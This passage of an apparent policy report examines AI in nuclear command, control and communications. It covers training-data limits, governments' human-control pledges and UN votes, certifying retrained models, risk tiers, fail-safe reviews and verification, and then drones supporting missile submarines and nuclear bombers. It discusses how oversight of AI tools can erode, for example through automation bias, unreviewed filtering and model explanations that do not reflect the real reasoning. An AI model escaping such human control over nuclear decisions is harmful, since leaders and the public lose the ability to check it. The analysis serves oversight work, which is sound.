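| Defending networks | Traffic logs and past intrusions | Good for familiar attacks, weaker for new methods |
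| Modelling warhead ageing | Laboratory measurements, past nuclear tests and simulations | Fairly good, but direct tests of aged warheads are scarce |
| Sorting missile tracks | Test launches, regional wars and simulations | Good for known missiles, uncertain for a large attack |
| Finding and labelling targets | Satellite images and intelligence records | Mixed, because labels get old and opponents hide |
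| Judging an opponent's intent | Past crises, exercises and war games | Poor |
| Advising on nuclear use | Simulations and a few historical crises | Too little to validate the advice |

Good data lets engineers measure how often a tool fails, though it does not make the tool safe by itself. The tasks best supplied with data also give frequent feedback. When a program predicts that a machine will fail, a mechanic can inspect the machine, and engineers can add the result to the training data. Warhead modelling has slower feedback, but the laws of physics limit what can happen, and scientists can compare a model with measurements from dismantled weapons.

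Missile warning falls in between. Every test launch lets engineers check a program again, but a good record on single launches is weak evidence of how it would handle a mass attack.

Analysts may never learn whether a political judgement was right. If a rival disperses its missiles and then brings them back, they may not find out whether it was bluffing, defending itself or preparing an attack that it later abandoned, so they cannot reliably label the event for training the next model. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* lists the "dearth of training data" among the technical barriers to trusting AI with nuclear decisions. More computing power can generate more simulated crises, but these do not show what rivals intended in real ones.

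## Rules that keep people in charge of nuclear use

Nobody can fully test AI advice on nuclear use before a real crisis, so governments have mostly tried to limit the danger by promising that people will stay in control. At least five of the nine nuclear-armed states have publicly accepted some form of this principle, but they differ on how much of the process a person must control. Six of the nine voted against a United Nations resolution on the subject.

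### What governments have promised

The main commitments sound alike but cover different parts of nuclear command.

| Commitment | Who made it | Operative words | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western pledge, 2022 | United States, Britain, France | "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions | Warning and advice as well as launch, if they count as critical |
| Understanding of November 2024 | United States, China | "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | The decision itself |
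| Section 1638, December 2024 | U.S. Congress | "positive human actions in execution" of a president's decision | Weapons, orders and their execution |
| Resolution 80/23, December 2025 | UN General Assembly | "human control and oversight" | Nuclear command systems as a whole |

The 2022 Western pledge goes further than any other commitment a nuclear-armed state has accepted, because it includes the work of informing a leader. The understanding between President Biden and President Xi Jinping covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. It is a political affirmation without definitions or inspections, but it brought in China, which had not joined the 2022 pledge.

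In the passage Hays quotes from Section 1638 of the defence act for fiscal year 2025, Congress states that AI should not compromise three nuclear safeguards: the working of the weapons, the checks that an order is genuine, and the human actions needed to carry it out. The list omits missile warning and advice, so a tool could distort a president's picture of an attack without clearly breaching the section. The section is also a statement of policy and bans nothing. A 2023 bill would have barred federal spending on any system that launched a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control, but it lapsed when that Congress ended.

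The most demanding text is UN General Assembly resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), which Mexico proposed, according to Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*. The Assembly demanded human control and urged nuclear-weapon states to publish policies affirming that their command systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. It also asked them to explain, voluntarily, how they put those policies into practice. The resolution is not legally binding. The Singapore research school RSIS (2026) sees its main value as giving countries a place to keep discussing the subject, which the Assembly also put on its agenda for 2026.

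### Why nuclear-armed states opposed the resolution

The Assembly adopted resolution 80/23 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) lists the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea among the opponents. RSIS reports that all nuclear weapons states either opposed the text or abstained. China was not among the opponents, so it must have abstained, although it had accepted human control a year earlier.

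Britain and France had already promised much of what the resolution demanded, and the Assembly quoted their policy. Neither country opposed a broader resolution on military AI, which passed the same day by 167 votes to 5, so they presumably objected to something in the nuclear text. One likely reason is that the Assembly treated human control as a temporary measure "pending the total elimination of nuclear weapons". Another is that the nuclear resolution, read literally, might require a person to oversee every automated radio link, while the British and French promise applies only to critical actions.

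The United States voted against both resolutions. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, notes that it had supported a similar text on military AI in 2024. This time its delegation objected that the broader resolution could lead to "a global governance regime" with centralised control over a critical technology. That objection is only indirect evidence of why the United States opposed the nuclear resolution. In the same year as the votes, General Cotton repeated the American promise to Congress to keep a human in the loop. Washington evidently saw no contradiction between following such a rule at home and rejecting an international one.

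Russia also opposed both resolutions, and it resisted the idea at the 2026 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the main agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons. InDepthNews (2026) reports that only Russia opposed language on AI in nuclear command in the early drafts, and that the final draft omitted this language. The conference ended without an agreed document, the third in a row to do so, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks*. The diplomats cited in Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) described a dispute between the United States and Iran over how the document should treat Iran's nuclear programme, so AI does not seem to have caused the failure.

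Russia's reasons are harder to establish. A rule on human control could raise questions about Perimeter, the Soviet-era retaliation system. Some strategists think partly automatic retaliation has deterrent value. Russia may also dislike a standard that three rival governments wrote first. Both explanations are inferred from Russia's behaviour.

India's position shows that a state can accept the principle without joining the Western pledge. Ballawar (2026), in *Human Control and India's Nuclear Doctrine in Age of AI*, finds that resolution 80/23 and India's 2026 statement to the Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating forum in Geneva, both express the conviction that human judgement must remain at the core of nuclear decisions. Many countries repeated the point at UN talks on military AI that year. Proposals there ranged from a binding ban on AI in targeting to a voluntary pledge, according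 to the Arms Control Association's *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*.

States without nuclear weapons have continued to press for more rules. On 4 December 2026, the 75 parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons called on every nuclear-armed state to keep its weapons under human control. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference (Lederer, *UN conference warns nuclear nations against AI use*, 2026). Speakers at a related forum had warned that AI could leave leaders less time to defuse a crisis (Karim, *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons*, 2026). The boycott is consistent with what the Observer Research Foundation's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026) says, which is that rivalry and the divide between nuclear and non-nuclear states limit what the UN General Assembly can achieve.

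### Authorising a launch and informing the decision

A president could have sole authority over nuclear weapons but little control over the reasons for using them. For example, if software narrowed a dozen possible responses to two and the president picked one, that would still fully satisfy the understanding between the United States and China.

Whether the Space Force's project for filtering missile tracks satisfies the 2022 pledge depends on what counts as "critical to informing" a decision, which the three governments have not publicly defined. If the software hides rejected tracks from operators, it dismisses possible missiles without human review, which breaks the pledge on a strict reading. A looser reading would allow this because people approved the filter and still judge the remaining tracks. The strict reading may be practical, since about 6,500 tracks a month is roughly nine an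 hour. Staff could at least glance at each rejected track, though not if hundreds arrived together.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) questions what meaningful control would consist of if AI sped up a crisis so much that leaders needed AI to keep up. The Federation of American Scientists describes how control can weaken without any change in the rules. Automation bias encourages a shift in which the person who used to make the decision first approves the machine's suggestions and eventually only watches.

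Human control also has to start before a crisis. Daryl Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association, argued in its *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026) that faster operations could endanger oversight of both a decision and the plans behind it. If software helped choose the targets in a standing plan and nobody examined its assumptions at the time, a president with seven minutes to decide could hardly examine them later.

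### Certifying software that keeps changing

American surety rules limit the risk of accidental detonation and require engineers to certify equipment that connects to a nuclear weapon or performs a critical step in its use. The Air Force keeps a master list of certified items. A team independent of the developers searches the most sensitive software for any code path that could help arm or launch a weapon without authorization. When developers change a certified program, the Air Force must decide how much of this work to repeat.

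The procedure suits fixed-rule software because a reviewer can find the lines that check an order and confirm that an update did not change them. A trained model's behaviour comes instead from millions or billions of numerical weights, and retraining can change nearly all of them at once. If engineers retrain a warning model to recognise a new missile, it may also begin to treat an old missile differently, and comparing the weights before and after retraining would not reveal this.

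Testing can replace some of the inspection, but it takes a very large number of trials. To show that a system makes no more than one dangerous error in a million uses, testers need about three million trials without such an error, by the same arithmetic that gave 3,000 real missiles in a row. They have to start again after retraining, because the earlier trials tested a different program. With monthly updates, they would need 36 million trials a year, which only simulations could supply.

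The Nuclear Threat Initiative warns that AI may undermine assumptions behind past safety reviews, including that systems behave largely as designed and that engineers can adequately test them. Freezing the model restores some confidence in these assumptions, but only if certifiers freeze its instructions and any database it searches as well as its weights. A change to the instructions or database can alter a language model's answers even without retraining.

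Engineers could instead certify the boundary around the model. For example, a one-way data link would let the model receive sensor readings but give it no route to the launch system. Engineers could inspect the link by ordinary methods, no matter how often the model is retrained. Certifying the model itself is a research problem. Hays points to Assured Autonomy, a programme of the Pentagon's research agency DARPA that aims to certify how AI systems behave in hostile or unfamiliar conditions. Hays treats success there as a precondition for using AI where the stakes are existential.

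A secure boundary keeps an AI model from affecting the weapon, but the model's conclusions can still mislead the president who reads them. There is no published equivalent for misleading briefings of the surety limits on accidental detonation.

### Hays's three risk levels

Hays proposes sorting uses of AI by the harm they could do, so that the strictest rules apply where a mistake could be catastrophic.

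| Level | Possible harm | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| High | Catastrophic or irreversible | Launch without human approval; launch-on-warning decisions based on opaque models; crisis advice that leaders treat as authoritative under time pressure |
| Medium | Worse decisions, more errors or instability | Sorting information in command centres; help with targeting; automatic rerouting of messages |
| Low | Little direct strategic effect | Predictive maintenance; equipment monitoring; training simulators |

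The levels are useful because they classify tools by what they do, regardless of how advanced they are. A simple program with authority to trigger retaliation belongs in the top level, while a sophisticated language model that plays the enemy in an exercise belongs in the bottom one. A buyer could therefore set testing requirements before knowing which technology a contractor would offer.

But a tool's risk level can change even if its software doesn't. Sorting reports for a routine morning meeting is a medium risk on Hays's scale. During a missile warning, when nobody has time to look at the discarded reports, the same tool comes close to giving authoritative advice. Even equipment monitoring could be dangerous if it wrongly declared a radar faulty and officers then dismissed a real attack. It would be safer to rate each tool by the most dangerous situation in which staff could plausibly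 use it, and to switch it off or restrict it outside the situations testers have covered.

The Federation of American Scientists suggests how the Pentagon could turn such a scale into a procedure. Several agencies, including DARPA and STRATCOM, would write a common framework for assessing risks, and STRATCOM and the Pentagon's AI office would apply it. DARPA and the AI office would also join the Nuclear Weapons Council, which oversees modernisation of the arsenal and currently has no members who specialise in AI. Their membership would bring AI expertise into purchasing decisions early. The weakness is that STRATCOM would be judging tools it wants to use.

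### Reviews, tests and explanations

Fail-safe reviews address that conflict of interest. They are periodic, independent examinations of whether a country's nuclear systems could allow accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use. The United States carried out one in the early 1990s, and Congress ordered another in December 2021. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants every nuclear-armed state to conduct new reviews that take account of AI.

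Such a review would have to begin with an inventory, because governments have only a limited understanding of the risks that AI is bringing into their nuclear systems. Reviewers would need to list the software that STRATCOM buys and also trace a sample of briefings back to their sources, which might include an image classifier in another command or a chatbot on an analyst's desk. The Nuclear Threat Initiative adds that the people who build advanced models generally don't understand nuclear operations, and many nuclear operators don't understand the models, so a review team would need both kinds of expert.

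Hays recommends testing individual tools with attacks by friendly experts, stress tests and continuous checks after they enter service, but finds that commercial secrecy and excessive compartmentalisation hinder independent testing. A contractor may refuse to show testers how its model works, and the military may refuse to show the contractor the data on which the model failed. The government could solve the first problem by making access for testers a condition of the purchase contract.

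Separate data paths, like those for infrared and radar warnings, would limit the damage from errors that testing missed. Advice could be separated in the same way, with one team preparing an assessment without AI while another used the tool. Commanders would see both assessments before the teams compared notes. This takes more staff and time, so it suits planning and slow crises best.

In Arms Control Today's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), Kimball proposes that nuclear-armed states hold technical talks on "firebreaks", automatic barriers that would stop AI-enabled actions from leading to nuclear escalation. These barriers would have to satisfy the always/never rule, which requires that nuclear weapons always work when validly ordered and never otherwise. A barrier that also blocked a valid presidential order would make the deterrent less reliable, and no military would accept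 it. The most workable version might be a gate with fixed rules that rejects any command from a machine account and passes properly authenticated human orders.

Hays also wants commanders to be able to see, in clear, sequential steps, why a system reached its conclusion. An explanation an officer can check looks more like a list of evidence than an argument. It might state that two satellites have detected four missiles, that no radar has confirmed them, and that the estimate assumes the chance of an attack was one in a thousand before the detection. The officer can then call the radar site and question the assumption. A language model's stated reasons, by contrast, may not be the ones that produced its answer.

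Hays suggests giving the president screens that show the trade-offs between several courses of action, including diplomatic ones, instead of a yes-or-no choice. He also proposes letting qualified operators flag and correct AI outputs, with a record of every version, much as Wikipedia editors do. This could preserve lessons that would otherwise be lost when staff leave. If each correction immediately changed the model, the process would conflict with certification, so operators would do better to attach corrections to the outputs and leave retraining for the next scheduled update.

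### The terms set by AI companies

Governments buy much of their AI from private companies, whose terms of use also limit what governments can do with it. These terms have generally become looser for military customers. OpenAI's public policy banned "military and warfare" uses until January 2024, when the company removed the phrase but kept a ban on using its models to develop or use weapons. Meta's licence for its Llama models forbade military and nuclear uses, but in November 2024 the company made an exception for American national security agencies and their contractors.

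OpenAI has addressed nuclear work more directly. In January 2025 it agreed to supply models to the US national laboratories, including for work to reduce the risk of nuclear war and secure nuclear materials. It said it would review these uses selectively and that researchers with security clearances would advise on safety.

In February 2026 Anthropic refused a Pentagon demand to allow all lawful uses of its Claude models, and insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Neither exclusion would clearly cover a model that summarised missile warnings for a president, because a person would still decide whether to launch. Most military contracts are unpublished, so some may contain stricter nuclear terms.

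A company would struggle to enforce even strict terms of use. Once its model runs on a classified network, the company may not see what officers ask it. The military can also change suppliers, or use a model with downloadable weights that its developer can no longer withdraw. Company terms can delay a use or prompt debate about it, but they are a weak substitute for a rule the government imposes on itself.

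### Promises that nobody can verify

The most serious objection to all these commitments is that a rival cannot check them. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, contrast AI with the missiles covered by the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987. The treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. The two carried different warhead arrangements, so inspectors could tell them apart by measuring the neutrons they gave off, and neither side had to trust the other's word.

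Inspectors cannot measure software this way. A government could show them a launch system that requires human approval, then install another version after they left. They could try to work out how a neural network functions from its internal parts, but Fujimoto and Benz judge that the methods for doing this cannot yet provide evidence that all experts would accept. Inspectors would find it even harder to tell whether officers question a tool's advice or approve it automatically. Nuclear-armed states are also unlikely to let a rival study their command systems closely, because the same knowledge would help in an attack.

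Defenders of such promises usually reply that a promise can affect a country's own weapons even if nobody else can verify it. Officials turn policy into requirements, contractors build to those requirements, and crews train on the result. If a specification requires a person to approve each step, removing that person later means redesigning equipment, rewriting procedures and explaining the change to Congress. Command systems last for decades, so a requirement set during the present modernisation could remain in force through several governments.

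There is some evidence for this effect in the United States. The language of the 2022 pledge reappeared in Cotton's 2025 statement, and Congress put a related principle into law. But these are only words, and outsiders have little way of knowing whether the pledge has changed a specification or stopped a purchase. It is even harder to tell for Russia or China.

How believable a promise of human control is without inspectors depends on what it covers. A promise to keep the launch decision in human hands is fairly believable, because leaders have a selfish reason to keep it. A machine that could start a nuclear war would take away their most important power. A promise to keep humans in control of warning and advice is harder to trust, because speed and convenience give every military a reason to let software do more. Verification is therefore weakest where governments are most tempted to cheat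 or to gradually let software take over.

Fujimoto and Benz suggest starting with confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness and cooperation without setting limits that need verification. Nuclear-armed states could exchange definitions of human control, describe their testing standards or disclose which functions they have closed to AI. Hays also raises the possibility of a hotline for incidents involving AI systems. Arms Control Today's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) likewise argues that security agreements must turn the broad principle of human authority into operational safeguards. A government could lie in these exchanges, but it would first have to work out its own answers, which some may not have done.

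Kimball also proposes that states move away from plans for prompt nuclear retaliation. This would strengthen human control more than most rules about software, because it would remove much of the time pressure. A president who did not have to decide before missiles hit the silos could wait for radar confirmation, ask for the raw data and hear from advisers who disagreed with the software's assessment.

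## Drones that support submarines, bombers and missile bases

Promises of human control cover warning, advice and launch, so armed forces can still use drones for other work around nuclear weapons, such as clearing a submarine's route out of port or scouting ahead of a bomber. If these drones work, they would strengthen second-strike capability, because more of the nuclear force would survive an attack and reach its targets. Armed forces already use some of these drones and governments are paying to develop others, but many are only proposals.

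### Tasks under water

Underwater drones suit the start of a missile submarine's patrol better than the rest of it. The submarine is easiest to find as it leaves port, because an opponent knows where the voyage starts. In the open ocean it relies on silence, and a drone travelling with it is one more thing an opponent could hear.

*Autonomous Systems in the Underwater Domain* (Furgolle, 2026) lists nine missions that the US Navy proposed for underwater drones in 2004, including clearing mines, mapping the ocean and relaying messages. Navies still use them mainly for surveillance and mine clearing. The table covers the tasks that would help a missile submarine.

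| Task | Status | Autonomy needed | If the drone fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking the exit route for mines | Fielded for mine clearing in general | Low to moderate: follow a route and sort objects on the seabed | A breakdown delays departure; a missed mine could sink the boat |
| Checking for trailing vessels | Funded, at the trial stage | High: recognise a quiet submarine and decide when to report it | The boat may leave with a hostile submarine behind it |
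| Surveying the seabed | Fielded | Low: follow a planned path | The map has a gap, or an opponent recovers the data |
| Acting as a decoy | Simple decoys fielded; long-range drones proposed | Moderate: imitate a submarine's sound and movements | The opponent ignores it, or learns that a submarine is near |
| Extending the submarine's sensors | Funded for attack submarines, proposed for missile submarines | High: work for long periods without instructions | The crew misses a threat or reacts to a false one |
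| Guarding the port | Suitable drones on sale; use at nuclear bases mostly unpublished | Low to moderate, with guards deciding on any use of force | Nets, fixed sensors and patrol boats have to cover the gap |

To check for mines, a drone follows a planned path and scans the seabed with sonar. Software compares the images with an earlier survey, and a diver or a remotely operated vehicle inspects anything new. Suppose the channel is 30 kilometres long and one kilometre wide, and the sonar covers a strip 200 metres wide. The drone has to make five passes, a total of 150 kilometres, which takes about 16 hours at 5 knots (9 kilometres an hour). Three drones could finish in under six hours.

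The survey goes out of date as soon as someone lays another mine, so the navy has to repeat it shortly before a submarine leaves. But if the drones appeared only before departures, their presence would reveal the schedule. Surveying all the time avoids this but requires more drones and staff. France already uses minehunting ships to keep the approaches to Brest open for its missile submarines. According to Furgolle, France ordered eight large drones for mine clearing and seabed surveillance at the end of 2024, with an option on eight more.

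Detecting a submarine that is waiting to follow a missile submarine is much harder than detecting a mine. Active sonar, which sends out sound and listens for echoes, quickly drains a small drone's battery. Passive sonar only listens, but it works mainly at low frequencies and needs a long towed antenna. Larger drones can carry better equipment. In 2024 France's defence procurement agency signed an agreement with the shipbuilder Naval Group to design and test a large underwater combat drone, based on a ten-ton prototype. Furgolle reports that the trials will assess its use against submarines and its possible use in support of French missile submarines.

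This is the clearest public link between a large underwater drone and a particular nuclear force, but the drone is only a demonstrator. France has paid to find out whether such a drone could help its deterrent, and has not publicly committed to buying a fleet. The French Sénat complained that the 2026 bill updating the country's military spending plan did not address the future of extra-large underwater drones.

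Britain is planning a broader project, Atlantic Bastion, which would use drones in the air, on the surface and under water to watch for Russian submarines across the North Atlantic. British missile submarines would presumably benefit, since they cross part of that area on their way to patrol.

Surveying is the easiest of these tasks. Temperature, salt content and pressure bend the path of sound in the sea, so a crew that knows the local conditions can better judge where to hide. Underwater gliders, which move forward by slowly sinking and rising, can measure these conditions using very little power. Furgolle puts the cost of a military-grade glider at about €250,000. However, if gliders repeatedly map one remote stretch of ocean, an opponent may guess that submarines patrol there.

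During the Cold War, American missile submarines carried the Mobile Submarine Simulator, a torpedo-shaped decoy that imitated the sound of the submarine that launched it. Marine Link's *UUV Integration Will Transform Submarine Tactics* (2024) proposes that modern drones do the same, or cover a submarine's escape by flooding enemy sensors with noise and false echoes. The article is mainly about attack submarines, which hunt ships and other submarines and may have to fight to escape. The crew of a missile submarine on patrol wants to avoid being searched for in the first place. A noisy decoy in an empty sea could prompt a search, so it would be most useful near port or after an opponent had already found the submarine.

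Drones could also act as remote sensors. In one arrangement that Marine Link describes, a drone sends out a sonar pulse while the submarine silently listens for the echo. In another, several drones listen from different places and pass on what they hear. The US Navy has launched a Remus 600 drone from a torpedo tube of the attack submarine USS Delaware and recovered it, and Britain has run similar trials. Each drone on board usually takes the place of a weapon. The Delaware has room for about 25 torpedoes and mines, so five drones would replace about a fifth of them.

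Guarding a port avoids several of these problems. The drones can recharge nearby, cables can connect seabed sensors to the shore, and the base does not need to hide its position. However, harbours are noisy and often murky. The US Navy has used trained dolphins and sea lions to find intruding swimmers at its missile-submarine base at Bangor, in Washington State, which suggests that this work is difficult for machines. Guards also need to know which drones are their own, because an attacker could send one that looks and sounds similar.

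### Energy, speed and navigation

Most underwater drones run on batteries, which severely limit how long they can operate. The Remus 600, which is more than four metres long and weighs about 240 kilograms, can run for about 70 hours on one charge, depending on its equipment. That is about 4% of a missile submarine's patrol, which often lasts around ten weeks.

Going faster uses up the battery very quickly. The drag of the water rises roughly with the square of speed, so the power needed to overcome it rises with the cube:

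Propulsion power ≈ constant × speed³

If a drone doubles its speed, it needs eight times the power, so its battery lasts an eighth as long and it covers a quarter of the distance. The table applies this rule to a hypothetical drone that can run for 80 hours at 4 knots, and leaves out the power used by its sensors and computers.

| Speed | Running time | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|
| 4 knots | 80 hours | 320 nautical miles |
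| 8 knots | 10 hours | 80 nautical miles |
| 12 knots | 3 hours | 36 nautical miles |

Furgolle gives 5 to 10 knots as the drones' usual cruising speed. A drone could keep up with a missile submarine on slow patrol but would soon fall behind if the submarine had to escape. Larger drones carry more energy but are harder to launch. The cranes on ordinary warships can handle only one or two tons, so a ten-ton drone generally has to start from a pier or a specialised ship.

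Engineers are working on hydrogen fuel cells and underwater charging stations. A charging station near a home port could let several drones take turns on watch. A station in a patrol area would be a fixed object that an opponent could find, and someone would have to go there to repair it.

Batteries can also endanger the submarine that carries them. Furgolle judges lithium-ion batteries not quite reliable enough yet for military use. In 2008, lithium-ion batteries caught fire while charging and badly damaged an American mini-submarine at Pearl Harbor. A similar fire inside a missile submarine could end its patrol or kill crew members.

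Navigation is difficult because satellite positioning signals do not reach a submerged vehicle. A drone starts from a known position and measures its own movements, often using sonar to track its speed over the seabed. Small errors accumulate, and with good instruments the total is typically around 0.1% of the distance travelled, or about 370 metres after 200 nautical miles. A drone checking for mines could therefore report a clear path that was hundreds of metres from the real one.

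The drone can correct its position by surfacing, by comparing the seabed with a stored map or by listening to sound beacons. Beacons work well in a home port, where the navy can place them in advance. Surfacing is riskier, because radar, aircraft or passing ships may detect the drone. The map method requires an earlier survey of the area, and governments often keep such surveys secret, even from allies.

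These limits affect how much autonomy a drone needs. A drone in a harbour can follow a programmed route and signal an operator for help, but in the ocean it may have to work without instructions to avoid a fishing net, classify an unfamiliar sound and decide whether to return. Furgolle finds that most drones still follow programs and react within set limits, and that complex missions without outside help are a long way off.

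### How a transmission could betray the submarine

Radio is of little use between a drone and a submerged submarine, because the drone is too small to carry the kilometres-long antenna needed for very low-frequency signals. The two have to communicate by sound instead.

An acoustic modem typically sends a few hundred to a few thousand bits per second over a few kilometres. At 1,000 bits per second, a 100-character warning takes about a second to send, while a one-megabyte sonar image takes more than two hours. Sound travels through seawater at about 1,500 metres per second, so even an immediate reply from ten kilometres away arrives more than 13 seconds after the original message was sent. Drones partly avoid these limits by using onboard computers to identify objects and sending only a short text message.

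An opponent may hear the message however short it is, and does not have to decode it to learn that something is there. Suppose listening equipment locates the drone, and the opponent knows that its modem has a range of about five kilometres. If the message was meant for a submarine, the submarine is probably inside a circle of about 79 square kilometres around the drone. An opponent who had been searching one million square kilometres could cut the search area by a factor of nearly 13,000.

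The opponent might not know whether the drone was sending to a missile submarine, an attack submarine or a buoy, but would have good reason to look. Several messages over a few hours could also reveal the submarine's course. A reply would be even more dangerous, because the sound would come from the submarine itself.

Marine Link suggests secure, very short bursts of sound, which are harder to detect but can still be detected. A thin cable between the drone and the submarine would be quieter, but it could snag and would limit how far apart they can move. The drone could also store what it hears until the submarine recovers it, which works for a survey but is too slow to warn of an approaching vessel.

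The navy could program the drone to stay silent unless it detects a threat, but the submarine's crew could not then tell whether a silent drone had found nothing or had broken down. Regular "all clear" messages would solve that problem, but each one would give an opponent another chance to hear the drone. For a missile submarine in the open ocean, the safest choice may often be to have no drone nearby.

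An adversary that recovers a lost drone can also learn from it. In 2016 the Chinese navy seized an American underwater drone near the ship operating it and returned it a few days later. Furgolle thinks the seizure probably helped China develop its own drones. A drone captured after working with a missile submarine could hold recordings of the submarine's sound or a record of where the two had been. Encryption and devices that erase the data or destroy the equipment reduce this risk but make drones more expensive.

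### The French combat drone

France plans to use a combat drone to help its nuclear-armed Rafale F5 aircraft get through enemy air defences. The F5 is the next major version of a fighter that already carries nuclear missiles. It will carry the new ASN4G, a hypersonic nuclear missile due around 2035.

The armed forces minister, Sébastien Lecornu, announced the drone at the sixtieth anniversary of France's strategic air forces. According to *Ordre du jour* (Lecornu, 2024), the F5 should be able to penetrate the strongest defences and reach the point where it fires the ASN4G. A stealthy drone would fly ahead to prepare the way. Lecornu said the drone would carry out reconnaissance, air combat and ground attack. These missions are also useful in a conventional war, so the drone is not solely a nuclear support aircraft.

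It helps to be hard to see on radar, though a small improvement achieves little. The distance at which a radar detects an aircraft varies with the fourth root of the aircraft's radar reflection:

Detection distance ≈ constant × (radar reflection)^¼

If the drone reflected one hundredth as much radar energy as the Rafale, a radar that could detect the Rafale at 300 kilometres would detect the drone at about 95. Flying towards the radar at 900 kilometres an hour, the drone could go nearly 14 minutes past the point where the Rafale would be detected before being detected itself. It could use that time to locate radars and send back their positions so that the Rafale's crew could avoid them.

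A French test in 2026 used a simpler version of this teamwork. Clubic's *Nouvel exploit français avec un drone qui détecte un radar lointain* (2026) describes a joint flight by a current Rafale and a Harmattan AI drone. The drone detected a radar several tens of kilometres away, and the Rafale simulated an attack on it. The test shows that the two aircraft can share a target, but on a nuclear mission they would face many radars, heavy jamming and an opponent trying to shoot them both down.

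Jamming makes it hard to decide how much autonomy to give the drone. Dassault Aviation's *Unmanned combat aerial vehicle program kicks off* (2024) promises autonomous control with a human in the loop. Theatrum Belli, a French defence site, reports that France opposes fully autonomous lethal weapons but uses weapons with some autonomy under human control. If jamming cut the link, the drone could still fly and observe, but a strict rule requiring human approval would prevent it from firing. The French government would have to decide in advance whether to accept that limit or relax the rule. Neither choice would affect control of the nuclear missile, which stays with the Rafale's crew and the president.

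If the drone failed, the Rafale's crew would know less about the defences ahead and might have to take a longer route, continue at greater risk or turn back. It would be unwise to make a nuclear strike depend on a new and complex drone, so France could send more than one and train crews to fly the mission without them.

The French government has funded early development of the stealth combat drone, but the drone's future is less certain than the 2024 announcement suggested. When that announcement was made, Dassault already had a first contract and was aiming for 2033. The company can build on nEUROn, a European stealth drone that first flew in 2012 and had made more than 170 test flights by 2024. Yet the French Senate complained that the 2026 spending bill also did not address the combat drone's future. Parliament's update became law that August.

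Work on the aircraft itself is moving faster. Saury and Conway-Mouret (2025), in *Équipement des forces (Programme 146)*, expected the first F5 in 2033 and argued for an engine with nine tonnes of thrust instead of 7.5, partly because the ASN4G will be heavier than the present missile. Boero (2026), in *Ça s'accélère grandement pour le futur Rafale F5 français*, reported the first preparatory contracts in September, with full development due to begin at the end of 2026. In November the procurement agency delivered to its test centre a Rafale fitted out as a flying laboratory for the F5. That aircraft will not be fully operational until 2028, according to Lausson (2026), in *Rafale F5*.

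The F5 has also become more important to the French deterrent. France had planned to move the ASN4G eventually to a new fighter developed with Germany, as Fayet (2026) explains in *La dissuasion nucléaire française à l'épreuve d'un nouvel ordre européen*. That project has since collapsed, and France is now investing in the F5 and in drones to accompany it, as Newdick (2026) reports in *France Accelerates Rafale F5 Upgrade After Collapse Of FCAS Next-Gen Fighter Project*. Leclerc (2026) writes in *« C'est fini. C'est derrière nous. »* that the French plan still includes a heavy drone and that the bill would be €5 billion if the United Arab Emirates does not contribute. France and the Emirates have signed a common strategy for the F5, according to Aviation Week's *France, UAE Sign Common Strategy On Rafale F5 Development*, so the Emirates may still contribute.

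The next public milestone is a 2028 trial in which a Rafale will fly with a collaborative combat aircraft, a drone designed to work alongside a crewed fighter. Aviation Week's *France Broadens CCA Ambitions With 2028 Rafale Trial* links the trial to the French air force's wider preparations for autonomy and AI. A successful trial would show that a pilot can manage such a drone, but it would be weaker evidence that the larger stealth drone will be ready by 2033, because the drone in the trial may be a different, simpler design.

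### Escorts and tankers for American bombers

The United States has done a good deal of work on drones that accompany, refuel and connect aircraft, but mostly for conventional forces.

| Task | Status | Autonomy needed | If the drone fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escorting bombers | Funded for fighters, proposed for nuclear bombers | High, because jamming may cut the link | The bomber has less warning and fewer decoys |
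| Refuelling | Funded for aircraft on carriers, proposed for bombers | Moderate: hold a steady course and react to the other aircraft | The bomber may be unable to reach its target or return |
| Relaying messages | Fielded in conventional war, proposed for nuclear orders | Low: hold position and pass on signals | The message has to arrive by another route |
| Patrolling missile bases | Fielded by Russia for mobile missiles; limited American use | Low: fly a route and send pictures | Guards have to go and look |

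In late 2021 the Air Force secretary, Frank Kendall, proposed an unmanned companion for the B-21, the new American stealth bomber. By summer 2022 he had concluded it was unlikely to be worth the cost. A bomber flies so far that a drone with the same range would have to be large and expensive too. The Air Force has since concentrated on drones for fighters, and its first two designs flew in 2025. Their published combat radius is about 700 nautical miles, while a B-52 can fly more than ten times that distance without refuelling. These drones could accompany a bomber for only part of its journey, taking off from a base closer to the target.

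The B-52 also needs an escort less than the Rafale does, because it can fire nuclear cruise missiles from more than 2,000 kilometres away and stay outside most air defences. Stealth bombers do fly into defended airspace, but a nearby drone with a larger radar reflection or a busy radio link could make them easier to find.

Smaller drones that the bomber carries avoid the problem of range. In the 1960s and 1970s, B-52s on nuclear duty carried the Quail, a jet-powered drone that looked like a B-52 on radar. By the early 1970s, radar operators could usually tell the two apart in tests, and the Air Force later retired the Quail. Its modern counterpart, the Miniature Air-Launched Decoy, can fly about 900 kilometres along a programmed route, and one version also jams radars. The Air Force bought it for conventional air campaigns. The Quail's history suggests that such decoys need regular testing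 against new radars, because an old decoy may give bomber crews false confidence.

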